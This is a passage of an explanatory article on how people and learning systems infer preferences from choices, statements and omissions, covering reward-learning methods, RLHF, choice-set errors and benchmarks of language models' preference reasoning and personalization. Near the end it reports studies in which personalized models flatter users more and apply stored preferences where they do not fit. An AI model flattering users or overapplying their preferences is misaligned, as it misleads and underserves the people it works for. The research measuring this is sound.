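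The researchers' explanation is that an extreme feature makes observers feel they know more about the chooser. The seven studies had more than 2,000 participants in total, according to *Clinton voters inaccurately fixate on Trump's extreme positions* (Dolan, 2018).

The heuristic has some basis, because a more extreme feature does make the inference a little safer. Suppose half of all people care about weather, and a city is otherwise as good as the alternative. Someone who doesn't care about weather moves there 50% of the time. If the weather is glorious and gives the city an advantage of 3 for people who care about it, those people move there 95% of the time, so 66% of the people who move care about weather. If the weather is merely pleasant, with an advantage of 1, the figure is 59%.

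An extreme policy is different because it attracts some voters and repels others. Suppose that of 100 voters, 25 care about immigration and like a candidate's policy, 25 care and hate it, and 50 don't care. If the candidates are otherwise equally appealing and the policy is worth 3 points either way, the candidate gets about 24 votes from the first group, 1 from the second and 25 from the third. Half of the candidate's voters care about immigration, the same share as in the whole electorate. About 95% of the policy's supporters vote for the candidate, but only 48% of the candidate's voters support the policy. IESE Insight makes the same point: someone who wants a border wall may well have voted for Trump, but the inference that someone who voted for Trump wants the wall is weaker.

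The election study measured the observers' error against what Trump voters said about themselves, and some of those voters may have played down immigration when talking to researchers. Barasz also told Dolan that some people really are motivated by an extreme feature, and that her team has no data on how often observers get it wrong.

### When the speaker gives a reason

To learn Tom's reason, Nadia can listen to the one he gives. *Introspective access to value based multi attribute choice processes* tested whether people know how they choose. Participants chose between options that differed in several features, then reported how much weight they thought they had given each one. The researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the choices. Over five studies, the reports were often accurate, and more accurate than the guesses of informed observers.

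Suppose Tom says, "I prefer this one because it's light." He has said that lightness mattered. He has also suggested that price didn't, by the same reasoning that made "the Thai one" suggest that he didn't like the Indian restaurant. The calculation carries over with "light", "cheap" and "light and cheap" in place of "Thai", "Indian" and "both". If Tom cares about both features, he mentions only lightness 25% of the time. Using the estimates Nadia reached after his choice,

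$$P(\text{both} \mid \text{"light"}) = \frac{0.38 \times 0.25}{0.31 \times 1 + 0.38 \times 0.25} = 23\%$$

If she had only ruled out "price only" and ignored what else he could have said, she would have put the chance that price also mattered at 55%.

When a feature is too obvious to mention, leaving it out is weak evidence that the speaker doesn't care about it. Nearly everyone would rather pay less, so Tom may see no need to mention price. If he leaves it out 80% of the time when he cares about both weight and price, the chance that he cares about price is 49% after he says "light", not much below 55%.

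The inference that he doesn't care about price fails if he never noticed that the prices differed, because he might care a great deal once he knew. It also fails if the laptops cost the same, since price then gave him no reason to prefer either one. He may also have looked only at laptops he could afford, in which case price had ruled out others before he compared these two.

Suppose the laptop Tom chose was lighter but more expensive. He wouldn't give the price as a reason for choosing it, however much he minds paying more. Nadia can infer that the lower weight was worth the extra money to him, but not that he is indifferent to money.

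### Treating unmentioned features as irrelevant

Software that learns a reward function from comparisons has the same difficulty as Nadia, because a comparison alone doesn't include a reason. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) use what people leave unsaid to learn more from each comparison. Their main example is a forager choosing between mushrooms that differ in features such as colour, smell and weight. The method assumes that a mushroom's reward is the sum of the rewards for its features.

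1. The person says which of two mushrooms they prefer. They also compare the mushrooms feature by feature, answering questions such as whether they prefer the size of the first or of the second.
2. They describe in words which features were important.
3. The program treats every feature they didn't mention as irrelevant to this comparison. It creates new comparisons by swapping the two mushrooms' values on those features, and it keeps the person's answer.
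4. It fits a reward function to all the comparisons with the logistic choice rule, giving equal weight to the answers about whole mushrooms and the answers about single features.

If a mushroom has six features and the person mentions one, the program can swap any combination of the other five, which gives up to 31 new comparisons from one answer. Peng and colleagues considered letting an unmentioned feature take any possible value. That would assume the feature never matters to the person, so they more cautiously used only the two values the person had seen.

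Applied to Tom, the method takes his preference for the light, cheap laptop "because it's light" and adds a preference for a light, expensive laptop over a heavy, cheap one. Let $l$ be the advantage he gives to lightness and $c$ the advantage he gives to cheapness. In the original comparison the laptop he chose is ahead by $l + c$, and in the new one by $l - c$. Fitting a reward function means making this sum as small as possible:

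$$\ln\left(1 + e^{-(l+c)}\right) + \ln\left(1 + e^{-(l-c)}\right)$$

Whatever the value of $l$, the sum is smallest when $c$ is zero, so the two comparisons push the program towards concluding that price doesn't matter to Tom at all. The new comparison doesn't require this, since he would usually take the light, expensive laptop as long as lightness mattered more to him than price. If he left price out because it was obvious, he might not take that laptop, and the program would have attributed to him a preference he doesn't have.

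Peng and colleagues first tested the method on simulated people with known reward functions, in which all six features, three or one mattered. The method learned an accurate reward function from fewer comparisons than a method that used only answers about whole mushrooms. The gain was largest when few features mattered. But the simulated people always named exactly the features that mattered, so the features they left out never misled the program.

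A second test used descriptions of flight preferences that people had written for an earlier study, such as "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". The language model GPT-4 identified which of eight features mattered in each description. Averaged over 20 reward functions, the method again learned faster than one using comparisons alone.

Finally, 36 online participants each answered 30 questions about mushrooms, with 12 people for each of three kinds of question. The method still did best, especially when few features mattered. People who compared every feature without describing the important ones found the task harder than people who only compared whole mushrooms. Those who also described the important features reported no reliable increase in difficulty or frustration, though groups of 12 are too small to show that the effort was equal. The researchers had given every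 participant a reward function to follow, and someone working from a list of what matters is unlikely to leave out a feature because it seems too obvious to mention. The study therefore didn't test that kind of omission, which should worry a listener most.

Some preferences don't divide into features. Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers a football to a basketball without caring separately about bounciness, colour or size.

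### Attaching reasons to comparisons

The mushroom method needs a list of features, which a robot working from camera images doesn't have. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) propose ReCouPLe, a method that doesn't need one. In their example, a person teaching a robot arm always compares a large red box with a small blue one and always prefers the large one. Size and colour vary together, as lightness and cheapness do in Tom's laptops, so the robot may learn to pick up red boxes. ReCouPLe uses the person's stated reason to prevent this.

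1. The person compares two recordings of the robot's movements and gives a reason, such as "because it picks up the large box".
2. A language model turns the reason into a list of numbers, $\psi$, and the description of the task into another, $\theta$. A separate network turns each recording into a list of the same length, $\phi$. The reward for a recording is $\phi \cdot \theta$, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results.
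3. The method splits each recording's list into a part that lies along the reason and a remainder:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\lVert \psi \rVert^2}\,\psi \qquad\qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}$$

4. Training adjusts the network so that the reward from the first part predicts the person's choice under the logistic choice rule. In the strict version, training also makes the reward from the remainder equal for the two recordings. In the looser version, the remainder may differ, but by less than the part along the reason.
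5. A further penalty keeps the reason's share of the total reward below a set limit, so that the remainder doesn't disappear.

Suppose the lists have only two numbers, one for lightness and one for cheapness. Laptop A is (2, 2), laptop B is (1, 1), the reason "because it's light" is (1, 0) and the task is (1, 1). A's reward is 4, of which 2 lies along the reason. B's reward is 2, of which 1 lies along the reason. The remainders are 2 and 1, so the strict version penalises the network for the difference between them until it stops giving A any credit for being cheap.

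In the first test, simulated robots had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube had the same colour throughout each task. The researchers then swapped the colours. The figures below show how often each method gave the better movement a higher reward after the swap. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Picking up the larger cube | Placing the larger cube |
|---|---|---|
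| Comparisons only, one task | 54% | 83% |
| Comparisons only, both tasks | 60% | 82% |
| An adaptation of the method of Peng and colleagues | 62% | 80% |
| ReCouPLe, strict | 82% | 94% |
| ReCouPLe, looser | 63% | 81% |

The strict version still reached 78% on picking up the cube when only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason. But with four tasks, the adaptation of the mushroom method beat it at pulling the cube, 91% to 86%.

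A program supplied all the preferences in this test and always gave the same true reason, that the cube was larger. In a harder test, the reasons varied. The program picked one at random, favouring those that contributed most to the difference between the two movements. Under its rule, if a laptop was ahead by 2 for lightness and by 1 for low price, the program would give only lightness as the reason 73% of the time, although price accounted for a third of the advantage. In those cases, the strict version would wrongly train the network to ignore price.

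Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues expected the looser version to do better with such reasons, but the evidence is mixed. On a task that neither version had trained on, the strict version scored 66%, the looser one 63% and comparisons alone 55%. But when the researchers trained the robot with misleading background colours and then swapped them, the looser version scored 79% and 90% on two tasks, against 71% and 76% for the strict one. Training on comparisons from a single task gave scores of 23% and 11%, much worse than guessing, because the robot had learned to go by the colours.

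The researchers acknowledge that reasons from real people may be unreliable or expensive to collect. None of their tests used any.

### Using language to mask irrelevant features

A person can also teach a robot by moving its arm along a path. This is a choice among all the paths the arm could have taken, so it leaves the same doubt about the reason. If the path bends away from a laptop and towards a person, either might explain the bend. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, use a spoken or written instruction to settle it. (IRL stands for inverse reinforcement learning, which means working out a reward function from behaviour.)

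1. The person demonstrates a path and adds an instruction, such as "Stay away from the laptop."
2. If the instruction is vague, such as "Stay away", a language model compares the path with the shortest one available and rewrites the instruction to include what it thinks the person left out.
3. A language model marks each of the 19 numbers that describe the scene, such as the laptop's position, as relevant or irrelevant to the instruction. These marks are the mask.
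4. Training looks for a reward function that makes the demonstrated paths likely. It also adds random noise to each irrelevant number in turn and penalises any change in the reward.

A simpler method would set the irrelevant numbers to zero. But if the language model wrongly marked the laptop's position as irrelevant, the robot could never learn that it matters. With a penalty, strong evidence from the demonstrations can outweigh a mistake in the mask. In the simulations, setting numbers to zero worked well with perfect masks and badly with the language model's masks, while the penalty worked with both.

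The researchers simulated people with preferences about five things, such as how close a coffee mug should come to a laptop or a person's face. A method that used the instructions but no mask needed about 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well as the method with a mask.

They then made the instructions vague by leaving out either the object or what to do about it. The language model's rewritten instructions included the right one 76% of the time.

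| Instruction used to make the mask | Share of numbers marked relevant that were relevant | Share of relevant numbers that the model marked |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 53% | 91% |
| Rewritten | 71% | 88% |
| Clear | 79% | 100% |

Rewriting removed many of the false alarms, but it didn't reduce the number of relevant features the model missed. Missing a relevant feature is the more harmful error, because the penalty then discourages the robot from learning something the person cares about.

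For a test on a real robot, two experts recorded 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences the researchers had set. Using masks reduced the gap between the robot's chosen paths and the best available path by 45%, and using perfect masks reduced it by 59%.

A mask can only remove features from an existing description. If Tom says he chose a laptop because it was quiet, but the program has recorded only weight and price, it has nothing to mark as relevant. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a method that can also add features, for example when a user tells a robot carrying coffee, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!"

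1. A language model checks whether the robot's features already cover the complaint. If they don't, it adds one, here the distance to the laptop, and writes the code to measure it.
2. It guesses the broader purpose and widens the feature to match, so that the robot also keeps away from phones and other electronics.
3. It goes through the list and removes features that no longer seem relevant, such as the distance to a wooden bowl.

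The robot then learns from demonstrations how much each remaining feature matters. In a simulated grid with seven kinds of mistaken feature list, FLEX earned between 91% and 100% of the possible reward. A method that could only add features fell as low as 59%, and one that could only remove features from a long starting list fell to 43%.

Twelve people also typed their own corrections to a simulated robot, and they rated FLEX higher than either of the other methods for understanding what they meant. They chose their own wording, but the researchers had told them what the robot should avoid, so the corrections didn't express their own preferences.

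When people leave something unsaid, FLEX assumes they mean what most people would, and its creators expect it to struggle with personal or surprising preferences. If Tom says he chose a laptop because it was light, a language model might infer that he wants something easy to carry and start favouring small screens. That would suit many buyers, but not one who edits films and needs a light laptop because of a bad shoulder. FLEX also ignores how strong a preference is, so it would learn nothing from "Stay even further away" about how far to stay from the laptop.

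### Asking about what the person left unspecified

When Tom hasn't mentioned price, a program can ask him to choose between a light, expensive laptop and a heavy, cheap one. Suppose the program assigns equal probability to Tom caring only about lightness and only about price. His choice gives an average of 0.16 bits of information about which feature he cares about if that feature is worth 1 point to him, and 0.72 bits if it is worth 3.

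*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) applies this to robots that have already seen some demonstrations. Someone showing a robot how to carry a knife may keep it well clear of the stove but pay less attention to its distance from other people. The robot might wrongly learn that distance from people doesn't matter.

1. The program sorts the features into three groups, using an earlier method by the same researchers. Some are features the person handled carefully, some matter to the task but got too little attention, and some are irrelevant.
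2. It keeps what it learned from the demonstrations about the carefully handled features. For the neglected ones, it discards what it learned and treats every possible importance as equally plausible. For the irrelevant ones, it sets the importance close to zero.
3. It shows the person two movements and asks which is better, choosing the pair whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most. Since most of the uncertainty is about the neglected features, the movements usually differ in those.
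4. It can add an explanation that it is unsure about a particular feature and that the person should focus on it.
5. It updates its estimates with the logistic choice rule. If it gave an explanation, it assumes that only the features it named affected the answer.

In simulations with a robot arm, the researchers compared this with the standard method, which trusts the demonstrations on every feature. They scored each method by the true reward of the movements that its learned reward function ranked highest. The new starting estimates improved the score by 13% on average after five questions and by 11% after ten. The largest gain, 31%, came after four questions in a scene where the demonstrations had neglected two features.

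Twelve people then answered questions about a simulated robot carrying coffee, with and without the new starting estimates and with and without explanations. The researchers had told them the goals, such as keeping the mug away from the laptop, and had told the program which feature the demonstrations neglected. After ten questions, the starting estimates and the explanations had each reliably improved what the robot learned, and each helped more when combined with the other. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer, but people didn't reliably prefer having explanations, and some disliked concentrating on a single feature.

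In simulations where the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, explanations helped at first, but the robot's score fell as the questions went on. Because of this narrow focus, the robot learned about the named feature from the answers but not how to balance it against the others. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus once the robot has learned about the neglected feature, though they haven't tested this.

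The program also depends on people following its instructions. Suppose lightness is worth 2 points to Tom and a low price is worth 1. The program shows him a light, expensive laptop and a heavy, cheap one, with an instruction to focus on price. If he does, he picks the cheap one 73% of the time. If he weighs both features as usual, he picks the expensive one 73% of the time, and the program infers that he likes paying more. One participant in the coffee study was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, so real people may well weigh the other features too. Showing Tom two laptops of the same weight would avoid the mistake, but his choice wouldn't show how much extra weight he would carry to save money.

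## Building these inferences into a system that learns preferences

A program that learns what Tom likes has to make the same kinds of inferences as Nadia, using a formula. Whoever writes the formula decides in advance how the program will interpret a rejection or a silence.

### Fitting a reward function to comparisons

Suppose a lunch-booking program has recorded twenty of Tom's choices. Between Thai and Indian, he took Thai 8 times out of 10. Between Indian and pizza, he took Indian 6 times out of 10. The program looks for the ratings that make these choices most probable under the logistic choice rule, which means making this sum as small as possible:

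$$\sum_{\text{choices}} \ln\left(1 + e^{-(u_{\text{chosen}} - u_{\text{rejected}})/s}\right)$$

Each choice adds a term that is close to zero when the program rates the chosen option far above the rejected one, and large when it has them the wrong way round. With the noise $s$ set to 1, the best fit puts Thai 1.4 points above Indian and Indian 0.4 above pizza. Thai is therefore 1.8 points above pizza, so the program predicts that Tom will choose Thai over pizza 86% of the time, even though its data doesn't include a choice between the two.

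If Tom had chosen Thai all ten times, there would be no best fit, because every increase in the gap would make the sum a little smaller. Designers can avoid this by building in the assumption that enormous gaps are unlikely, but then the size of the fitted gap depends heavily on that assumption.

*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) describes other decisions a designer has to make. If the passing influences on a choice follow a bell curve, a similar formula called the probit replaces the logistic one. Other versions allow for people who can't tell two similar options apart, or who have several conflicting aims. A designer can also drop ratings and train a program to predict which of two options a person will prefer. That program could represent someone who prefers Thai to Indian, Indian to pizza and pizza to Thai, but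 it needs a great deal of data to learn that preferences usually aren't circular.

### What comparisons leave open

Multiply every rating and the noise by the same positive number $a$, then add any number $b$ to every rating. The choice probabilities stay the same:

$$\frac{(a\,u_A + b) - (a\,u_B + b)}{a\,s} = \frac{u_A - u_B}{s}$$

The number $b$ moves the zero point, so the program can't distinguish Tom, who likes both cuisines, from Ben, who likes neither. This does no harm while the program only has to pick between Thai and Indian, but it matters when the program has to decide whether to book anything for Ben, who would rather bring a sandwich. One remedy is to let people turn down both restaurants and to record a refusal as a choice of the sandwich. The sandwich then gets a rating like any other option, and for Ben both restaurants rank below it.

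The number $a$ changes the scale. Designers usually set the noise to 1 for everyone, which skews the totals when the program adds up ratings from several people. Suppose two colleagues each like their favourite restaurant 2 points more than the other's favourite. One chooses consistently, with a noise of 0.5, and the other erratically, with a noise of 2. The program will fit gaps of 4 and 1, so the consistent colleague's preference will count four times as much.

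Labels beyond the ranking can fill these gaps. Suppose the program asks Tom and Ben whether Indian food would be acceptable, and the chance that each says yes follows the logistic rule, with a noise of 1, based on how far his rating is above 5. Tom says yes 95% of the time and Ben 5%. A single yes therefore multiplies the odds that the program is dealing with someone like Tom rather than Ben by about 20. Thousands of choices between Thai and Indian could not distinguish the two. A label such as "much better" similarly gives evidence of how strong a preference is. Both kinds of label are imperfect evidence because people differ in what they call acceptable or much better.

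### Preferred and rejected answers

Companies use comparisons to train the language models behind chatbots, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Benavoli and Azzimonti note that its techniques resemble those for comparing objects such as foods.

1. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one.
2. A program fits a reward function to many of these picks, typically with the sum above.
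3. Training pushes the language model towards answers with a high reward, usually with a penalty for moving too far from how the model behaved before.

The losing answer is usually called "rejected", which invites Nadia's mistake about Indian food. Suppose one prompt asks for the capital of France and both answers are right, while another asks whether a mushroom is safe to eat and both answers are dangerously wrong. If the person picks the politer answer each time, the program receives the same feedback for both prompts, one answer marked as chosen and the other as rejected.

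Each comparison stays within one prompt, so the program could add 5 points to every answer about mushrooms without fitting the data any worse. This is harmless in step 3, which only compares answers to the same prompt, but it matters if a company uses the reward to decide whether an answer is good enough to show anyone. A label such as "neither answer is safe" would supply the missing zero point. The scale of the rewards does affect step 3. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty, so the model will move further from its earlier behaviour.

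### The cost of a wrong menu

So far the program has been given the options on the menu. Suppose it isn't given them, and it starts with even odds between "A is better by 1" and "B is better by 1". If A is better, the person picks A 73% of the time, and if B is better, 27% of the time. Each choice of A multiplies the odds that A is better by about 2.72, the ratio of those two probabilities. After ten choices of A, the odds are about 22,000 to 1.

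Suppose that B was never on offer. The person would have taken A every time whatever they thought of B, so the odds should still be even. If the system assumes B was available, more data makes its error worse, because each choice of A multiplies the odds again.

A little doubt about the menu prevents most of this. Suppose the program allows a 10% chance that B was never available on any of the ten occasions. Someone who likes A better by 1 would pick it ten times running only 4.4% of the time if B was available, and always if it wasn't. The odds in favour of A become

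$$\frac{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.044}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.000002} = 1.4$$

The program also becomes 84% sure, correctly, that B was never on offer. If the gap between A and B could be 5 points instead of 1, ten choices of A would be less surprising with B available, and the odds would reach about 9 to 1, still far from 22,000.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied this problem in robots. In their example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts, and a shopper buys the smaller, more expensive one because its flashy packaging made it the only one they noticed. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will infer that people like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

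To measure the damage, the researchers simulated people walking to a goal across four grids of squares, some covered in lava. A robot watched one walk and inferred how much the person minded lava and long walks. The researchers varied which walks the person could take and which ones the robot thought possible, then compared the robot's later performance with that of a robot that knew the true menu. The table shows the average loss in reward over 24 pairs of menus for each case.

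| The robot's list of options | Best option was open to the person | Best option was only on the robot's list |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some of the person's options | 0.04 | cannot happen |
| Adds options the person didn't have | −0.04 | 0.23 |
| Does both | −0.001 | 2.06 |

A negative number means the mistake helped. When the person took the best walk and the robot wrongly assumed there were extra options, the robot was on average less certain about the person's wishes than one that knew the true menu, but it performed slightly better. The median loss was zero in every case, so assuming the wrong menu often didn't change what the robot did. However, the largest single loss was 24.7, in the bottom right case.

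That case is so bad because the person's choice can be the worst thing on the robot's list. For example, Tom might be stuck at a station that sells only two stale pies and take the fresher one. If the robot's list contains that pie and every good restaurant in town but not the other pie, the robot will conclude that he likes stale food.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards a long list, which makes this case rarer. But a list that was too long produced the odds of 22,000 to 1. Adding an option helps if the person would have turned it down and hurts if they would have taken it, and the designer seldom knows which. The researchers also drew most of their menus at random, which they admit is unrealistic. In one more realistic test, the person considered only walks that ended at the goal, while the robot's list included a walk that avoided the lava but never reached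 the goal. That extra option left the robot 0.67 worse off. Keeping some doubt about the menu protects against both errors, and a robot can also check the menu with the person.

### Treating a statement as a choice among sentences

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed that a robot can interpret many kinds of human behaviour as choices, which people often make without meaning to. Someone who pushes a robot's arm away has chosen that push over other pushes and over leaving the arm alone. As Freedman and colleagues explain, the approach needs a list of what the person could have done and a way to translate each item into outcomes that a reward function can score.

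The same scheme works for remarks if the list of options contains the things the person could have said. Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, learned a reward function from language about choices between flights. Suppose Tom tells the lunch program, "Book the Thai place." Treating this as a choice among restaurants, the program learns that he preferred Thai to the others. It can learn more by treating it as a choice among sentences, because he could have said "I always want Thai" and didn't. Suppose the program starts out thinking it equally likely that he wants Thai every week or only today, and assumes he would mention a standing wish half the time. Since he didn't mention one, the chance that he wants Thai every week falls from 50% to 33%.

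A system can have the wrong list of sentences a person could have said, just as it can have the wrong list of restaurants he could have chosen. Suppose an app shows Tom two dishes with a button for each and no button for "no difference". If he likes both equally, he presses A half the time, and if he likes A better by 1, he presses it 73% of the time. Three presses of A therefore multiply the odds of "A is better" against "no difference" by about 3. But suppose the program's model wrongly includes a "no difference" button, which he would press 80% of the time if he liked both equally and never otherwise. The program would then calculate that an indifferent person presses A only 10% of the time, and three presses would multiply the odds by about 390.

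### Literal and instructive speakers

Treating a remark as a choice among sentences raises the question of whether the speaker chose it with the listener in mind. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) distinguish a literal human, who does what is best, from a pedagogic human, who acts to inform the robot. They ask which mistake is worse, taking a literal human for a pedagogic one or the reverse.

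In their example, a robot watches someone cross a park to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person takes the grass or the pavement with equal probability, but a teacher always takes the grass, to show that it's allowed. Suppose the robot starts at even odds and the person takes the pavement. A robot that assumes a literal person then puts the chance that grass is allowed at 33%, while one that assumes a teacher puts it at zero. That certainty is unjustified if the person just happened to take the pavement.

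Milli and Dragan proved that this holds for any task in which the person and the robot share the same goal. Write $U$(person, robot) for how well a pair does:

$$U(\text{teacher, expects teacher}) \ge U(\text{teacher, expects literal}) \ge U(\text{literal, expects literal}) \ge U(\text{literal, expects teacher})$$

The proof has three steps, one for each inequality. First, a robot that expects a teacher is by definition the best partner for one. Second, a teacher does at least as well as a literal person with a robot that expects literal behaviour, because the teacher adapts to it. Third, that robot is the best partner for a literal person. So a robot that expects literal behaviour does at least as well with a teacher as with a literal person, but a robot that expects a teacher can do worse than both of these pairings if the person is literal.

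They then used data from an earlier experiment, in which 60 people steered through grids where each of three colours was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty. The experimenters told some participants that another person would learn the colours by watching them. Expecting a teacher and getting a literal person was a worse mistake than the reverse, as the proof predicts. Even when people were trying to teach, the robot that expected literal behaviour did slightly better, though the difference was too small to be reliable.

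One reason is that only 70% of the people who were trying to teach fitted the model of a teacher better than the literal model. In simulations with this mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected a teacher fell to 90%, while the other robot's accuracy hardly changed. This explains only part of the result, since the robot that expected a teacher would still have been ahead at 90%, so real people evidently departed from the model in other ways too.

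Conversation may favour the instructive reading more than grids do, because people normally choose their words for the listener. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020) compared three models that learned from what people typed during live interactions. The "pragmatic" model came close to human performance, which the researchers attribute to implicature. Together, the two results suggest that a system should treat what a speaker leaves out as evidence, but as weaker evidence than if the speaker were a perfect teacher. This caution applies to the earlier method that treats every unmentioned feature as irrelevant, because that method assumes a perfect teacher.

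### How language models read preferences

Many newer systems use a language model to interpret what people say and do. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), the language model proposes preferences the person might have and estimates how likely the person's actions would be under each, and Bayes's rule combines the estimates. This works only if the model's estimates realistically reflect how people choose.

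Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, asked five models from 2024 to predict people's choices in 9,831 problems like "would you rather have $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10?" When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always taking the higher average payout, compared with only 0.48 for people's actual choices.

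They also gave the models the 47 choices between bags of sweets that Jern and colleagues had given students. GPT-4o compared the choices two at a time, and its final ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the students' ranking when it reasoned step by step and 0.65 when it didn't. For the electric shocks, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.51. So the better models interpreted choices much as people do, although they predicted choices badly. The researchers' explanation is that people also expect others to be more rational than they are.

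If that is right, agreement with human judges won't reveal the error, and the error has a large effect. A program that sets Tom's noise at 0.5 when it is really 1 multiplies the odds by 7.4 for each choice, instead of the correct 2.72. After five choices, it puts the odds at 22,000 to 1 when they should be 148 to 1.

More recent work tests whether models notice when stated preferences don't determine an answer. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and the open model OSS-120B) lists of preferences and asked questions about them, some of which the lists didn't answer. Accuracy was much lower on those questions, and close to zero in several settings.

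If Tom ranks Thai first, then Indian, pizza and burgers, we can't tell from his ranking whether he would rather have Thai one day and burgers the next, or Indian one day and pizza the next. On questions like this, all four models nearly always chose the set that contained the favourite, even when the favourite was the only item in its set and the other set had 20. They seldom mentioned that they were making an assumption.

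When asked whether someone preferred one item to another, based on a list that gave only some comparisons, Claude and Gemini tended to give an answer even when the list didn't support one. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B tended to stop too early and miss answers that followed from a chain of comparisons. Including "there is not enough information to decide" among the options helped overall, but in comparisons between single items it also led Claude to pick that option when the list did contain the answer.

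*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports that when a language model stands in for a person, the preferences it attributes to that person depend on how the researcher words the question and on which model is used. The paper recommends checking these preferences against real people's judgments where possible, and notes that people are inconsistent too.

To measure such errors, researchers need to know what the right inference would have been. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) uses a flight-recommendation task with a calculated benchmark, which starts with a probability for each set of preferences a traveller might have, updates these probabilities after each round of choices, and recommends the flight with the highest expected value.

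### Applying a preference where it doesn't belong

Assistants that remember users across conversations must decide whether a preference from one occasion applies to another. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 10 invented users, each with five stored preferences such as a humorous tone, emojis or a nickname. Ten models wrote messages for these users in 39 formal situations, such as applying to a bank for a loan. Human annotators had marked which preferences suited each situation, and another language model judged which appeared in the message.

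| Model | Applied preferences that didn't suit | Applied preferences that did suit | Applied unsuitable ones after an instruction to be selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 89% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61% | 88% | 41% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 53% | 88% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 87% | 22% |

One message to a financial adviser opened with "Hey there!" and emojis. Every model could recall all the stored preferences, so the errors weren't caused by poor memory. The instruction to be selective removed most of the errors for Gemini and Claude, and it lowered the use of suitable preferences by less than 4 points, though Yoon and colleagues emphasise that some errors remained. When the researchers compared versions of the same model with and without step-by-step reasoning, the version with reasoning applied more preferences, both suitable and unsuitable.

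*Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (Jang, Jun and Lee, 2026) examines where models go wrong. When asked only whether each preference suited the situation, Gemma-4-31B correctly ruled out 99% of the unsuitable ones. When it was asked to write the message, a judging model rated how strongly the unsuitable preferences came through at 9.4 on a scale from 1 to 10.

They then asked models to label each preference before writing. This reduced the problem in every setting. Gemma's score fell to 1.8, though Gemma also began to leave out suitable preferences. But the labels usually became less accurate. The smallest model, Ministral-3-8B, correctly ruled out 84% of unsuitable preferences when labelling was its only task, but only 19% when it also had to write the message.

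Jang and colleagues measured how strongly a model leaned towards "apply" over "suppress" for each preference. Just telling the model that it would have to write an answer shifted every preference towards "apply", but the model could still distinguish suitable preferences from the others about as well as before. Subtracting a fixed number, estimated on separate data, from each lean undid much of the damage.

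A stored preference can also affect answers to unrelated questions. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks what to buy for a moody cat, when the assistant knows that the user likes a lively home full of people. The paper attributes this effect to language models' tendency to reuse whatever text is in their context. *OP-Bench* (2026) adds that memory systems retrieve stored facts even when they are irrelevant, and that models then give those facts more attention than the question.

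Wang, Wu and colleagues found an effect closer to the exhaustive reading of Tom's answers. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), they gave 13 models 100 open-ended requests for advice on behalf of 50 invented people. For each request, they pooled the suggestions from all the answers, marked which would be useful to each person, and checked how many of those a personalised answer left out. Profiles and memories made this narrowing worse by 42% on average. They also made irrelevant references to the user worse by 46% and flattery by 62%, although the three measures differ too much to compare. If a model stops suggesting an Ethiopian restaurant after being told that someone likes Thai food, it has treated an option the user never discussed as one the user turned down.

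Models also fail to apply preferences where they should. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) tested preferences that a user hadn't stated but that followed from a stated one because the reason was the same. Models did worse on these than on the original preferences, though for several models a reminder to consider the user's preferences more than made up the difference. A model that goes by the wording of a preference instead of the reason for it will both overapply it and miss other cases where the same reason holds.

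### A procedure, and one case

These results suggest three habits for a system that learns from what people say.

1. Record the menu and the question along with the answer, in the speaker's own words, and note who chose the options.
2. Keep an estimate for every option, including the unmentioned ones, and let it stay uncertain until there is evidence about that option.
3. Ask when the answer could change what the system does, and by enough to be worth the person's trouble.

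*Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) describes the two errors to avoid in the third habit: building a response on an unstated assumption about the user, and asking something the user has already answered.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a rule for deciding. For each possible answer $y$ to a question, the system works out the best action $a$ it could then take and how good that action would be. It averages these over the answers and subtracts the value of acting now:

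$$\text{value of asking} = \sum_y P(y)\,\max_a \text{EU}(a \mid y) - \max_a \text{EU}(a)$$

EU is expected utility, the average value of an action given what the system believes. The system asks the question with the highest value, if that value outweighs the bother to the person. Dong and colleagues tested this method with two language models on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flights and online shopping. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But the language model itself estimated the probabilities, and Hosseini and colleagues' results are a reason to be wary of its estimates when there is little evidence.

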